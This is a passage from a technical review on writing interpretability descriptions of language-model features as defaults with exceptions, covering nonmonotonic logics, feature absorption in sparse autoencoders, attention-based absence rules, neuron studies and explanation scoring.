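To find the ranks, treat all the rules as strict implications and check which of their conditions could be true. Those conditions have rank 0. Then discard their rules and repeat the check on the remaining rules to find the conditions of rank 1, and so on.

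| Stage | Rules still in use | Condition that can now be true | Its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | capital, government, headline | $C$ | 0 |
| 1 | government, headline | $C \land G$ | 1 |
| 2 | headline | $C \land G \land H$ | 2 |

At stage 0, $C \land G$ cannot be true because the capital rule gives $F$ and the government rule gives $\lnot F$. At stage 1, the capital rule no longer applies, so $C \land G$ can be true as long as the name is not in a headline.

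The conditional $\alpha \mathrel{|\!\sim} \beta$ belongs to the rational closure if $\alpha$ has a lower rank than $\alpha \land \lnot\beta$, meaning that it would be more exceptional for the conclusion to fail than to hold. For "Washington said on Tuesday", the facts $C \land G \land \lnot H$ have rank 1. Adding $F$ raises the rank to 2, because the government rule excludes it at stage 1, while adding $\lnot F$ leaves the rank at 1. So the feature does not fire, and there is no second extension in which it does.

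No rule has to mention its exceptions. If the describer adds that the feature is normally silent on names of sports teams, the new rule gets rank 1 and the other ranks stay the same. The describer can add the convention about silence just as easily, using the unconditional rule "normally, the feature is silent". That rule gets rank 0 and moves the other three up to ranks 1, 2 and 3. In default logic, the same rule needed a blocking condition.

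When two rules of equal rank conflict and no rule of higher rank applies, as with medical text and code, rational closure supports neither conclusion. Computing rational closure is also not much harder than checking once whether a set of formulas can all be true together. For $n$ rules, Lehmann and Magidor's method needs at most on the order of $n^2$ such checks.

### The drowning problem

Suppose the describer adds that capital-city names normally make the model more likely to output a country name next, as in "Paris, France". Call this effect $N$. The new rule, $C \mathrel{|\!\sim} N$, has rank 0, like the capital rule.

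A reader who knows only that "Washington" is a capital-city name can conclude $N$. If the reader then learns that it stands for a government, rational closure no longer supports $N$. Both $C \land G$ and $C \land G \land \lnot N$ have rank 1, because the rule about country names has already been dropped by stage 1. Because government uses are exceptional in one respect, they lose every other default about capital-city names too. Logicians call this the drowning problem. Madzime and Meyer give the example of penguins. Because penguins are exceptional in not flying, rational closure may no longer conclude that they have beaks.

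Lehmann and Magidor knew about this behaviour and defended it. Suppose most Swedes are tall and blond, and Jon is a short Swede. Rational closure supports no conclusion about Jon's hair. If most short Swedes turn out to be blond, we can add that rule. But if the logic implied that Jon is blond, and half of short Swedes turned out to be dark, we would have no way to remove the conclusion, because "short Swedes are normally not blond" would be false too.

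Three years later, Lehmann, in *Another perspective on Default Reasoning*, proposed a different answer, the lexicographic closure, which Benferhat, Cayrol and colleagues, in *Inconsistency management and prioritized syntax-based entailment*, had reached independently. *A reconstruction of the multipreference closure* (2019) describes the idea as letting a class inherit as many as possible of the properties of more general classes, with preference for the more specific ones. To apply it, list the possible situations, count how many rules of each rank each situation violates, and compare the counts from the highest rank down. For "Washington said on Tuesday", there are four possibilities:

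| Feature | Country name next | Rank 2 violations | Rank 1 violations | Rank 0 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fires | more likely | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| fires | not more likely | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| silent | more likely | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| silent | not more likely | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The third situation is the best, so the reader concludes that the feature is inactive and that a country name is more likely. Rational closure compares only the highest rank at which each situation violates a rule. The last two rows tie on that measure, so rational closure yields no conclusion about country names.

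Lehmann traces the difference to two meanings of "normally". On the prototypical reading, "capital-city names normally do X" describes typical capital-city names and implies nothing about atypical ones. On the presumptive reading, it means that any capital-city name should be presumed to do X until there is evidence that it doesn't. Rational closure formalises the first reading, and lexicographic closure formalises the second.

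It isn't obvious which is better for feature descriptions. The inherited conclusion about country names may well be wrong, since when "Washington" means a government, the next word is more likely to be a verb than a country name. A describer can treat such a conclusion as a prediction to test, but a reader who relies on it without testing would be safer with rational closure.

Lexicographic closure is also sensitive to wording, so joining two sentences to save space can change what a description predicts. Suppose the describer merges two rules into "capital-city names normally make the feature fire and raise the probability of a country name". A government use violates this merged rule whether or not the feature raises the probability of a country name, so the last two rows of the table tie and the conclusion about country names no longer follows. Lehmann acknowledges that this sensitivity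 is probably a drawback, but argues that it comes with any presumptive reading.

### One condition, three systems

Madzime and Meyer start from classifiers made up of if-then rules, such as "fever predicts infection". People tend to read a narrower rule as an exception to a broader one, but a classifier may not resolve conflicts between rules that way. In a doctoral project on the subject, Madzime (2026) warns that if it does not, an exception is not guaranteed to override the default correctly.

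Each of their rules predicts one of two labels and has a body, which is a set of yes-or-no conditions joined by "and". One rule is more specific than another if its body contains all of the other's conditions and at least one more. Their classifier uses a policy called Most Specific Wins. It finds the rules that apply to an input, ignores any that are less specific than another applicable rule, and outputs the label on which the remaining rules agree. If no rule applies, it makes no prediction.

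Their condition, strict global exception closure, requires that if two rules predict different labels and some input could satisfy both bodies, one rule must be more specific than the other. "Fever predicts infection" and "rash predicts allergy" fail it, because a patient can have both symptoms and neither rule is more specific. "Fever predicts infection" and "fever with a rash predicts allergy" pass. The three capital-city rules also pass, and they have the same form as the paper's running example.

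The theorem covers inputs for which the reader knows whether each condition holds. If the rules meet the closure condition and at least one of them applies, Most Specific Wins gives the same label as rational closure, lexicographic closure and System W. System W is a newer system that compares which rules two situations violate rather than how many. If no rule applies, all three systems leave the label open.

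The proof first defines the exception depth of a rule. A rule that overrides nothing has depth 0. Otherwise, its depth is one more than the greatest depth among the less specific rules with the opposite label. The capital, government and headline rules have depths 0, 1 and 2, which are also their ranks. Madzime and Meyer show that this is no coincidence:

- Suppose a rule has a depth greater than $i$. Then some broader rule with the opposite label is still in use at stage $i$, so the rule's body leads to a contradiction, and the rule stays for the next stage.
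- Suppose its depth is exactly $i$. Take an input on which no more specific rule overrides it. If an opposing rule still in use applied to this input, then by the closure condition it would have to be narrower or broader. It can't be narrower, because of how we chose the input, and a broader one would make the rule's depth greater than $i$. So there is no contradiction, and the rule's rank is $i$.

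For any input, let $k$ be the greatest depth among the rules that apply to it. The situation in which the input has the opposite label violates a rule of rank $k$, while the one in which it has the predicted label violates no rule of rank $k$ or higher. All three systems compare the highest ranks first, so they all prefer the predicted label. For example, in "Washington warns Tehran", firing violates only the government rule, at rank 1, while silence violates the headline rule, at rank 2, so all three systems prefer firing.

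The proof also requires every rule to have at least one input on which no narrower rule reverses it. Consider "normally fires on capital-city names, except in headlines, and except outside headlines". A classifier can use these rules, and it always predicts that the feature won't fire. But read as conditionals, the rules contradict one another at every stage, and they imply both that the feature fires on capital-city names and that it doesn't. The remedy is to delete any rule whose exceptions cover it completely, and repeat until no such rule is left. Madzime and Meyer prove that these deletions never change a prediction.

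### What goes wrong without the condition

A small change to the capital-city description shows why the condition matters. Suppose the describer writes "Exception: fires if the name is in a headline" instead of "Exception *to that*". The third rule becomes $C \land H \mathrel{|\!\sim} F$. It conflicts with the government rule on "Washington warns Tehran", and neither rule is more specific, so Most Specific Wins gives no answer. But the new headline rule agrees with the capital rule, so it has rank 0, while the government rule still has rank 1. All three logics now imply that the feature does not fire, which is the opposite of what the describer meant.

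In other cases, the logics disagree. Suppose a feature normally fires on medical text, normally fires on German text, and normally doesn't fire on code, and a reader wants to predict whether it fires on a drug-dosing program with German comments. All three rules have rank 0. Firing violates one rule and not firing violates two, so lexicographic closure predicts that the feature fires. Rational closure and System W make no prediction. The describer could also change the count by splitting "medical text" into "text about drugs" and "text about doses", so that not firing violates three rules instead of two.

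The condition is stricter than it needs to be, though. Suppose someone tests the medical-text feature on medical software, finds that it fires, and adds that as a rule. The rules for medical text and for code still overlap without either being narrower, so the description still fails the check. Yet the new rule has rank 1, and all three logics give the right answer on medical software. A failed check is a reason to look at the overlap, but it doesn't prove that the description is ambiguous.

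### Rules from decision trees

Madzime and Meyer get rules that meet the closure condition by training an ordinary decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. They take a rule from every leaf, and from every earlier point in the tree where the majority label changes. These rules always meet the condition because two rules on the same path are nested, and two rules on different branches require opposite answers to some question, so no input satisfies both.

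They tested the method on three standard datasets, with 699 breast tumours, 8,124 mushrooms and 45,211 contacts from a bank's marketing campaign. The table compares the method with RIPPER, a widely used rule learner that applies its rules in a fixed order, and CART, which grows a full tree and takes rules only from the leaves.

| Dataset | Their accuracy | Their rules | Exception pairs | RIPPER accuracy (rules) | CART accuracy (rules) |
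|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | 0.946 | 13 | 8 | 0.950 (6) | 0.957 (34) |
| Mushrooms | 0.999 | 14 | 8 | 1.000 (8) | 1.000 (17) |
| Bank | 0.897 | 38 | 6 | 0.889 (24) | 0.867 (6,017) |

An exception pair is a rule and a more specific rule that overrides it. The paper does not report how deeply the exceptions nest. The bank result is less impressive than it looks, because 88.3% of the cases belong to one class and always predicting that class would be almost as accurate.

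These results show that rule lists with exceptions can be about as accurate as other classifiers, but not that exceptions make a list shorter. RIPPER's lists had no exceptions and fewer rules on all three datasets. The comparison with CART's 6,017 rules isn't quite fair, since CART had no depth limit, while Madzime and Meyer chose settings for their own method to produce compact lists. Every leaf has its own rule, so the leaf rules alone determine the tree's predictions, and the more general rules mainly help a person understand the list.

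### Checking a feature description

A description in English differs from these rule lists, but an editor can still use the test. The main step, which Reiter and Criscuolo's proposed tool suggests, is to compare rules with opposite predictions and test the model wherever two of them overlap and neither is narrower than the other. Ten rules have at most 25 such pairs. The theorem also requires two other steps. Before comparing the rules, the editor should write out each exception with the condition of the rule it modifies, so that "except where the name stands for a government" becomes "capital-city name that stands for a government". After comparing them, the editor should delete any rule that its exceptions cover completely.

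Finding the overlaps takes some knowledge of the world. "Silent on team names" and "fires on government uses in headlines" overlap only if a name can stand for a team and a government at once. A program that treats the conditions as unrelated symbols would report a conflict that a person would probably dismiss.

Vague words weaken the guarantee, because the check settles which rule has priority but not whether a rule applies. For example, "Brussels" often stands for the institutions of the European Union, and two judges could disagree about whether those count as a government. They would then make different predictions from the same description, even though it passes the whole check.

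The theorem also assumes a single label with two values. A graded feature therefore needs a threshold, and the rules may change with the threshold. If the capital-city feature fired weakly on government uses, they would be an exception at a high threshold but not at zero. A description that covers both when a feature fires and what it does to the model's output has two labels. Rational and lexicographic closure can then disagree, as in the drowning problem, even if the rules about firing pass the check.

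A more serious limitation is that the theorem applies only when the reader knows whether each condition holds, while defaults are most useful to readers who don't. Suppose a description has two rules, "fires on capital-city names in headlines" and "fires on capital-city names outside headlines", and a short snippet containing a capital-city name doesn't show whether it comes from a headline. Neither rule clearly applies, so Most Specific Wins gives no prediction, and a reader who treats no prediction as silence will expect the feature not to fire. But the feature fires in both cases, and that conclusion follows in every system that obeys the Or rule.

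Some features depend on relations between words. For example, describing a feature that fires on the second mention of a name requires comparing one token with an earlier one, which simple true-or-false conditions can express only clumsily. Researchers have extended conditionals to some richer logics, but Meyer (2026), in the abstract of a talk on those attempts, says many challenges remain.

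## Measurements of exceptions inside language models

Rules with exceptions are useful only if features have exceptions that someone can state. Researchers have found two ways such exceptions arise in language models. In absorption, a specific SAE feature takes over some of a general feature's cases, and the general feature doesn't activate on them. In an absence rule, one word suppresses a feature that another pattern would otherwise activate. Absorption is a by-product of training an SAE, so a different SAE of the same model may not have it, whereas absence rules come from the model's own attention weights.

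### How a sparsity penalty creates exceptions

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, explain the effect with the word "short", which starts with S. SAE training penalises the sum of the activations, so the penalty is higher if a general "starts with S" feature and a "short" feature both fire on the word. The SAE can reduce this penalty by building the "starts with S" direction into the "short" feature and leaving the general feature silent on that word.

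Their proof takes a few lines. Let $g$ be the direction that the model uses for "starts with S" and $s$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The model's internal state is $g$ for any other word starting with S and $g + s$ for "short". A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. Leaving out the constants, the encoder patterns and decoder directions of the two features are:

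$$e_1 = g - \delta s \qquad d_1 = g \qquad\qquad e_2 = s \qquad d_2 = s + \delta g$$

On "short", the general feature's activation is $(g - \delta s)\cdot(g + s) = 1 - \delta$, and the specific feature's is $s \cdot (g + s) = 1$. The reconstruction is $(1-\delta)g + (s + \delta g) = g + s$, which is exactly right for every value of $\delta$. On other words starting with S, the activations are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is again exact. Accuracy therefore gives training no reason to prefer one $\delta$ to another. But if "short" has probability $p$ and the other S words have probability $r$, the expected sum of the two activations is

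$$p(2 - \delta) + r$$

This falls as $\delta$ rises, so the penalty favours $\delta = 1$, at which the general feature doesn't fire on "short" at all.

$d_2$ gets longer as $\delta$ rises, but many SAE designs fix every direction at length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. With the lengths fixed, the activations on "short" sum to $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1.

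Chanin and colleagues also trained a tiny SAE with four features to see whether absorption would appear in practice. They gave four artificial concepts their own directions in a 50-dimensional space, with concept 0 present in 25% of inputs and each of the other three in 5%. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one feature for each. Then the researchers let concept 1 occur only with concept 0, still in 5% of inputs. The feature for concept 0 now fired only when concept 1 was absent, and the direction of the feature for concept 1 became a mixture of the two concepts' directions. The other two features still represented one concept each. In the formula, $p$ is 0.05 and $r$ is 0.20, so full absorption lowers the expected sum from 0.30 to 0.25.

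The best description of the first feature is now "fires on concept 0, except where concept 1 is present". This is a default with an exception, but the exception applies only to the feature, not to the concept it represents. The word "short" starts with S even though the feature for words starting with S doesn't fire on it, whereas penguins are a real exception to the rule that birds fly.

Absorption can also be partial. In another run, the researchers let the strength of concept 0 vary a little between inputs:

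| Strength of concept 0 | Strength of concept 1 | General feature | Specific feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The general feature now fires weakly on some of the absorbed inputs to correct the reconstruction. With a threshold of zero, only the last row is an exception, but with a threshold of 0.25, the last three rows are. When 5% of concept 1's appearances were without concept 0, the effect was weaker still, and the general feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00 on inputs with both concepts.

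### The "starts with S" feature in Gemma

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and the SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for it. They prompted the model for the first letter of a word, which is a good test because the correct answer is clear. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether the word starts with that letter. The probe doesn't depend on the SAE, so they could compare the SAE against it.

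In an SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 3, feature 6510 fires on most words that start with S. It doesn't fire on "short", although the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. Instead, feature 1085 fires, as it does on variants such as "SHORT".

Feature 6510 has an F1 score of 0.81, which combines precision and recall. Chanin and colleagues score the feature as a detector of S words, so their recall is the share of S words on which it fires. If the description "starts with S" is instead scored as a predictor of when the feature fires, that share is its precision, and their precision is its recall. In an invented example, there are 100 S words, and the feature fires on 75 of them and on 10 other words. As a detector, the feature has recall 75/100 = 0.75 and precision 75/85 = 0.88. The description has precision 0.75 and recall 0.88. F1 is $2 \times 75 / (100 + 85) = 0.81$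 either way, so it doesn't show how much of the error comes from gaps.

Two ablation tests, which remove a component and measure what changes, suggest that the model still uses the S direction for "short" despite the gap there. Chanin and colleagues first set features to zero on "short" and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell, relative to its average score for the other letters. Removing feature 1085 had a far larger effect than removing any other feature. To test whether this effect came from the S direction, they took out the part of the feature's direction that lies along the S probe and repeated the test with what was left. Removing the remainder had no significant effect, which indicates that the feature mattered because of its S component and not for some other reason, such as identifying the word so that a later layer could look up its spelling.

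Feature 1085's direction aligns with the probe only about a fifth as well as feature 6510's does, but feature 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as feature 6510 would be expected to. It therefore adds roughly the usual amount of "starts with S" to the model's state.

### How common absorption is

A general feature can also be missing because the SAE has split it into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, one of the Gemma SAEs has a feature for words starting with lower-case "l" and another for words starting with capital "L". Both can be described with narrower definitions that have no exceptions, so any count of absorption has to exclude such cases first.

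Chanin and colleagues do this in steps:

- Find the features that together track a letter. An extra feature counts as part of a split if adding it raises the F1 of a combined classifier by more than 0.03.
- Collect the words on which all of these features are silent but the probe is right, taking a random 200 if there are more.
- On each word, estimate the effect of removing each active feature.
- Count the word as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity to the probe above 0.025 and an effect at least 1.0 greater than the runner-up's. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

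The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe correctly identifies as starting with the letter.

The researchers chose these thresholds by inspecting the data, and they expect the result to be too low. The measure misses words on which several features share the S component or the general feature still fires weakly. It doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has already copied the letter to the end of the prompt and changing the original word has little effect.

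Even so, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and others they trained themselves on small Qwen and Llama models. Some of the ones they trained were TopK SAEs, which limit the number of active features. This limit creates a similar incentive, because keeping a general feature inactive lets another feature be active instead.

Absorption was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in those that allow fewer features to fire at once. This is good evidence that the exceptions come from the SAE, since exceptions that came from Gemma wouldn't become more common with a larger SAE trained on the same layer. Sparser SAEs also tended to produce letter features whose descriptions had high recall but low precision, as expected if the descriptions lacked exceptions. In SAEs with more active features, the descriptions tended to have low recall but high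 precision.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found another side effect of pressure for sparsity. Sparser SAEs concentrate more of their total activation in a few features, and these dominant features are harder to describe and more redundant than the rest. Zhang and Wang ask whether stronger sparsity separates concepts more finely or mainly suppresses the less dominant features, and absorption shows that an SAE can become sparser without separating concepts any further.

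First letters may be an extreme case, though. The word "short" always starts with S, while a government name is only sometimes the name of a capital city. The toy experiments suggest that when the relation is looser, a feature more often fires weakly than fails to fire at all.

### Exceptions that attention computes

In a language model, attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head divides its attention among the tokens so far, in shares that add up to 1. When one token gets more attention, the others get less. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) show in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* how this can suppress a feature.

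Take an SAE trained on the output of one head, and a feature in it with learned pattern $u$. Leaving out the constants, the match between this pattern and the head's output $y_t$ at token $t$ is:

$$u \cdot y_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i} \sum_j z_{j,i}\, v_j$$

Here $a_{t,i}$ is the share of attention that token $t$ gives to token $i$, and $z_{j,i}$ is the activation at token $i$ of feature $j$ in the head's input. The value score $v_j$ measures how far input feature $j$ pushes the output feature up or down. The shares depend on the input features as well:

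$$a_{t,i} \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_{q,k} z_{q,t}\, z_{k,i}\, s_{q,k}\Bigr)$$

The attention score $s_{q,k}$ measures how strongly a token with feature $q$ attends to an earlier token with feature $k$. Researchers can compute both scores directly from the weights of the model and the SAEs, without collecting examples.

If $s_{q,k}$ is high and $v_k$ is positive, the output feature tends to fire when a token with feature $k$ precedes a token with feature $q$. Friedman and colleagues call this a skip-gram rule. One feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small fires on "then" when "If" came earlier. An absence rule also needs a second feature, $k'$, on an earlier token, which they call a distractor. The distractor attracts more attention than $k$ but has a negative value score.

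Their clearest example is a feature that fires at the end of web addresses, on "com" after "://". It fires on an address at CNBC, the television channel, but not on "http://twitter.com", because "twitter" is a distractor:

| Earlier token | Attention score with "com" | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| "twitter" | 0.097 | −0.007 |

The value score of "twitter" is only slightly negative, so its main effect must be to draw attention away from "://". Suppose "://" normally receives 60% of the attention and "twitter" takes half of this. (These shares are invented, and for simplicity each input feature has an activation of 1.) The match falls from $0.6 \times 0.119 = 0.071$ to $0.3 \times 0.119 - 0.3 \times 0.007 = 0.034$. The negative value score accounts for only 0.002 of the loss of about 0.038. The match is still above zero, but if the feature's learned constant is negative,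 a weaker match can be enough to keep the feature inactive.

The examples that most strongly activate this feature contain web addresses without "twitter", so they would not reveal the exception. Someone who saw only these examples would describe the feature as "the end of a web address".

The exception also needs careful wording. "Fires on 'com' after '://'" and "silent on 'com' after 'twitter'" overlap, but neither condition is narrower than the other, so the pair fails Madzime and Meyer's closure condition. The describer should instead write "silent on 'com' after '://' if 'twitter' also came earlier". Exceptions are simpler to word for absorption because the absorbed cases all fall under the general concept, which makes each exception narrower than the default.

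### Features that count

Some features depend on both whether a word appears and how often. For example, one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small tends to fire more strongly when the word "games" has appeared several times.

The attention formula explains how this can happen. Suppose a text contains $n$ tokens that promote a feature, each with attention weight $w$ and value $v$, and $m$ distractors, each with weight $w'$ and value $-v'$. Let $R$ be the total weight of all other tokens, and suppose they have no effect on the feature. Then the match is:

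$$\frac{n w v - m w' v'}{n w + m w' + R}$$

Without distractors, this rises with $n$, as it does for "games". With distractors, its sign depends on whether $nwv$ is greater than $mw'v'$, so the feature can depend on which of two words is more frequent. Friedman and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a head can check brackets similarly, by subtracting the number of closing brackets from the number of opening brackets.

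A counting rule is hard to express as a list of defaults. "Fires after A" and "silent after B" conflict when both A and B appear, like the rules about Quakers and Republicans, but the model settles each case by adding up weights. One could write "except after B, unless A appeared at least three times", but the required number of A's may change with each additional B. "Fires if A outweighs B" is shorter and more accurate. Friedman and colleagues isolated only a few examples of counting, so nobody knows how often this problem arises.

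Distance between words could cause a similar problem. Friedman and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a feature that fires on "then" after "If", but not when the "If" came much earlier, because position features lower its activation. A describer could state that as an exception, but the cutoff would probably be gradual.

### How common absence rules are

Friedman and colleagues trained a separate SAE with 2,048 features on each attention head of GPT-2 small and sampled 100 features per head. For each sampled feature, they took the highest-scoring pair of earlier and current input features and looked for a distractor.

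The paper gives three figures for how often distractors were found: in over a fourth of features, over a third of skip-gram features, and a majority of skip-gram features. Most of the difference is explained by the appendix, which counts features separately for each layer and reports that distractors become more common in higher layers. The two lower figures refer to the first layer, while "majority" fits the model as a whole. The remaining gap between a fourth and a third may reflect whether one counts all features or only those with a skip-gram rule, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

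All three figures count features whose weights contain a possible distractor, which is weaker than showing that a feature has an exception in real text. The test requires a negative value score but sets no minimum size for it, and there are 24,576 input features to choose from, so some distractors would probably turn up by chance. The paper has no baseline with random weights. But the researchers checked only one pair per feature, so they could also have missed some distractors.

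Between 5% and 25% of the text examples that contain a feature's skip-gram pattern also contain the distractor, and the feature's average activation is lower on those examples. Leaving one of these distractors out of a description would therefore lower the description's precision by at most 5 to 25 percentage points, and by less if the feature often still fires, more weakly, when the distractor is present.

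Friedman and colleagues' insertion test is better evidence that the distractors cause the suppression. For features in the first layer, they found the word that most strongly activates the distractor and added one to four copies of it to the start of texts containing the skip-gram pattern. The average activation fell further with each extra copy. Any added word takes up some attention, so a comparison with neutral words would have made the result more convincing. The test also covers only the first layer, where each input feature corresponds to particular tokens. In higher layers, their rules are incomplete because they ignore the feed-forward layers in between.

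### SAEs that remove exceptions

Absorption comes from SAE training, so one response is to train SAEs differently. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs meant to represent general and specific concepts together.

The first, called a Matryoshka SAE after the nested Russian dolls, arranges its features in groups. The first group must reconstruct the model's state on its own, then the first two groups together, and so on. If the "starts with S" feature is in the first group and the "short" feature is in a later one, leaving "starts with S" off for the word "short" increases the training loss, because the first group's reconstruction then lacks the S component.

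The second is their own Tree SAE, which assigns specific features to general ones as children to parents. It sets a child's activation to zero unless its parent fires:

$$z_i^{*} = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z^{*}_{\text{parent}(i)} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the tree makes "short" a child of "starts with S", the parent can't be silent while the child fires.

Cao and colleagues tested these designs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 features. Both did better than TopK SAEs on absorption at every sparsity level tested. A third design for hierarchies, the Matching Pursuit SAE, did significantly worse than TopK, so designing an SAE for hierarchies isn't enough to improve on TopK.

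In an SAE without absorption, "starts with S" could be an accurate definition with no exceptions. A complete list of the exceptions to feature 6510 would then describe only a fault of one SAE. This is the best argument against putting much work into default descriptions of SAE features, at least until SAE designs stabilize.

But the new designs also have problems. Tree SAEs have many dead features, which never fire. Making a general feature fire more often can also make it fire where it shouldn't. In one Tree SAE, a feature that mainly fires on time words such as "weekdays" and "morning" also fires weakly on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". It isn't clear that the tree structure caused this, but the example shows how a feature could start firing on unrelated cases as well as the ones it used to miss. Its description would then have higher precision but lower recall, and would need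 a higher threshold or an "or" clause instead of an exception.

Cao and colleagues found this example while criticising a common test for parent and child features, which measures how often the supposed parent fires when the child does. The time feature always fires along with a political feature, so the test wrongly counts it as that feature's parent. Absorption causes the opposite error. Feature 6510 does not fire when feature 1085 fires on "short", so the test would reject the pair even though one feature really is general and the other specific. A search for exceptions that relied on this test would miss the absorbed ones.

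### Exceptions in single neurons

Another way to avoid absorption is to describe neurons. They are part of the model and don't depend on a second network, so any gap in what a neuron fires on comes from the model itself. Huang and colleagues' "days of the week" neuron, which didn't fire on "Thursday", is a possible example. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a basis as SAEs for tracing how a model produces an output.

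Cammarata's audits of Qwen3-32B found that about 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Nobody yet understands the other 2–4%. The recent claims that neurons are clean don't mean that such gaps are rare, because a neuron can have one main job and still have exceptions. For example, a neuron that fired on capital cities but not on governments would count as clean.

Cammarata attributes the remaining mess to extra cases too. During training, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. It makes a short description too narrow, so the description needs an "or" to cover the new case. It doesn't produce inputs that match the description but don't activate the neuron.

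Tigges and colleagues studied a newer Qwen model and found that most neurons have either a single function or one that matters far more than the others. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied, on each pass through the model, raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. This is a good reason to ignore weak activations when describing a neuron, but it has a similar limit, because it doesn't apply to inputs where the description predicts a strong activation and the neuron is silent. Tigges and colleagues also used descriptions to write texts that activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Researchers could look for exceptions by writing texts that match a description but leave the neuron silent.

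Shone and Dunlap measured what neurons contribute to the model's output, not when they fire. They found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. Gaps can't affect this finding, because a silent neuron contributes nothing. In the second part of their work, they describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Whenever it is active, it adds the same fixed vector to the model's state, multiplied by its activation. Only the size and sign of the contribution change with the context, so all exceptions belong in the description of when the neuron fires and none in the description of the vector.

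The neurons in many recent models are well suited to computing exceptions because their activation is the product of two quantities, one of which works as a gate. If the gate is close to zero, the neuron contributes almost nothing, whatever the other quantity is. In a capital-city neuron, for example, one quantity could respond to every capital-city name, while the gate could drop to near zero when the name stands for a government. None of the figures above measures how often this happens.

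A model with clean neurons could still be hard to describe. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Someone explaining one output of a larger model therefore has more neuron descriptions to check, even if each is simpler than expected.

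### Working out whose exception it is

If an SAE feature fires on capital-city names but not on "Washington" in "Washington said on Tuesday", the tests that Chanin and colleagues used on "short" can help explain why.

A researcher can first train a probe for capital-city names and apply it to the same internal state. If the probe doesn't detect a capital city, the model has probably stopped representing "Washington" as one, and the exception is in the model itself. If the probe does detect one, the researcher can look for another feature that carries the capital-city direction, perhaps one for the word "Washington", then remove that component and see whether the model's output changes. If it does, the SAE has absorbed the case into that feature. The removal is needed because a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

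Repeating the measurement with SAEs of other sizes also helps. An exception that appears in only one of them is probably an artefact. Agreement between all of them makes it more likely that the exception is in the model, but it isn't proof if the SAEs are similar, because Chanin and colleagues found absorption to be widespread in SAEs.

The "twitter" exception could come from both the model and the SAE. The attention weights make the head's output different after "twitter", so the model contributes to the exception. But the feature comes from an SAE, which might have a separate feature for Twitter addresses that has absorbed the general one. Friedman and colleagues compare the case to the splitting that Chanin and colleagues describe. A probe for web addresses on the head's output would help determine the source of the exception.

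The answer affects what the description should contain. For an absorbed case, it should name the feature that takes over: "Normally fires on words that start with S, but not on 'short', where feature 1085 supplies the S instead." Someone who uses feature 6510 to detect S words then knows to add feature 1085, and someone who switches off feature 6510 knows that the model can still spell "short". An account of how the model spells should omit this exception, which applies only to this SAE, but include any exception that the model itself computes, since any accurate method of extracting features would probably find it again.

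Describers can look for exceptions before a feature fails. In the toy model, absorption changes the weights so that the general feature's encoder contains a negative amount of the specific concept, and the specific feature's decoder contains some of the general concept. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this asymmetry to detect absorption, but warn that it may have other causes. For attention features, describers can use the value and attention scores to list possible distractors. Candidates from either method still need testing on real text.

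A feature can be described as a default with exceptions only if it has a general rule about text. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used weights to look for features tied to a coherent group of words, such as variants of "trust". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models qualified. That share depends on the cutoffs, and a meaningful feature, such as one for sarcasm, might fail to qualify. But Liu and Deng argue that some features mainly direct the next layer's attention and correspond to no recognisable token. A list of texts on which such a feature fires, with or without exceptions, would leave out what it does.

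## Whether automated scores notice exceptions

Nobody can check millions of feature descriptions by hand, so researchers rely on explanation scores, which measure how well a judge, usually a language model, can predict a feature's activations from its description. If adding a correct exception hardly changes the score, choosing descriptions by score won't reliably select the ones that include exceptions. How much the score changes depends on the scoring formula and on which texts the judge is given.

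### How the scores work

OpenAI introduced the first of these scores, simulation, for neurons in 2023. The judge receives the description and a set of texts, and predicts an activation for every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations, with the tokens of all the texts pooled. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes it as:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t} (a_{st} - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_{st} - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t} (a_{st} - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,t} (\hat{a}_{st} - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

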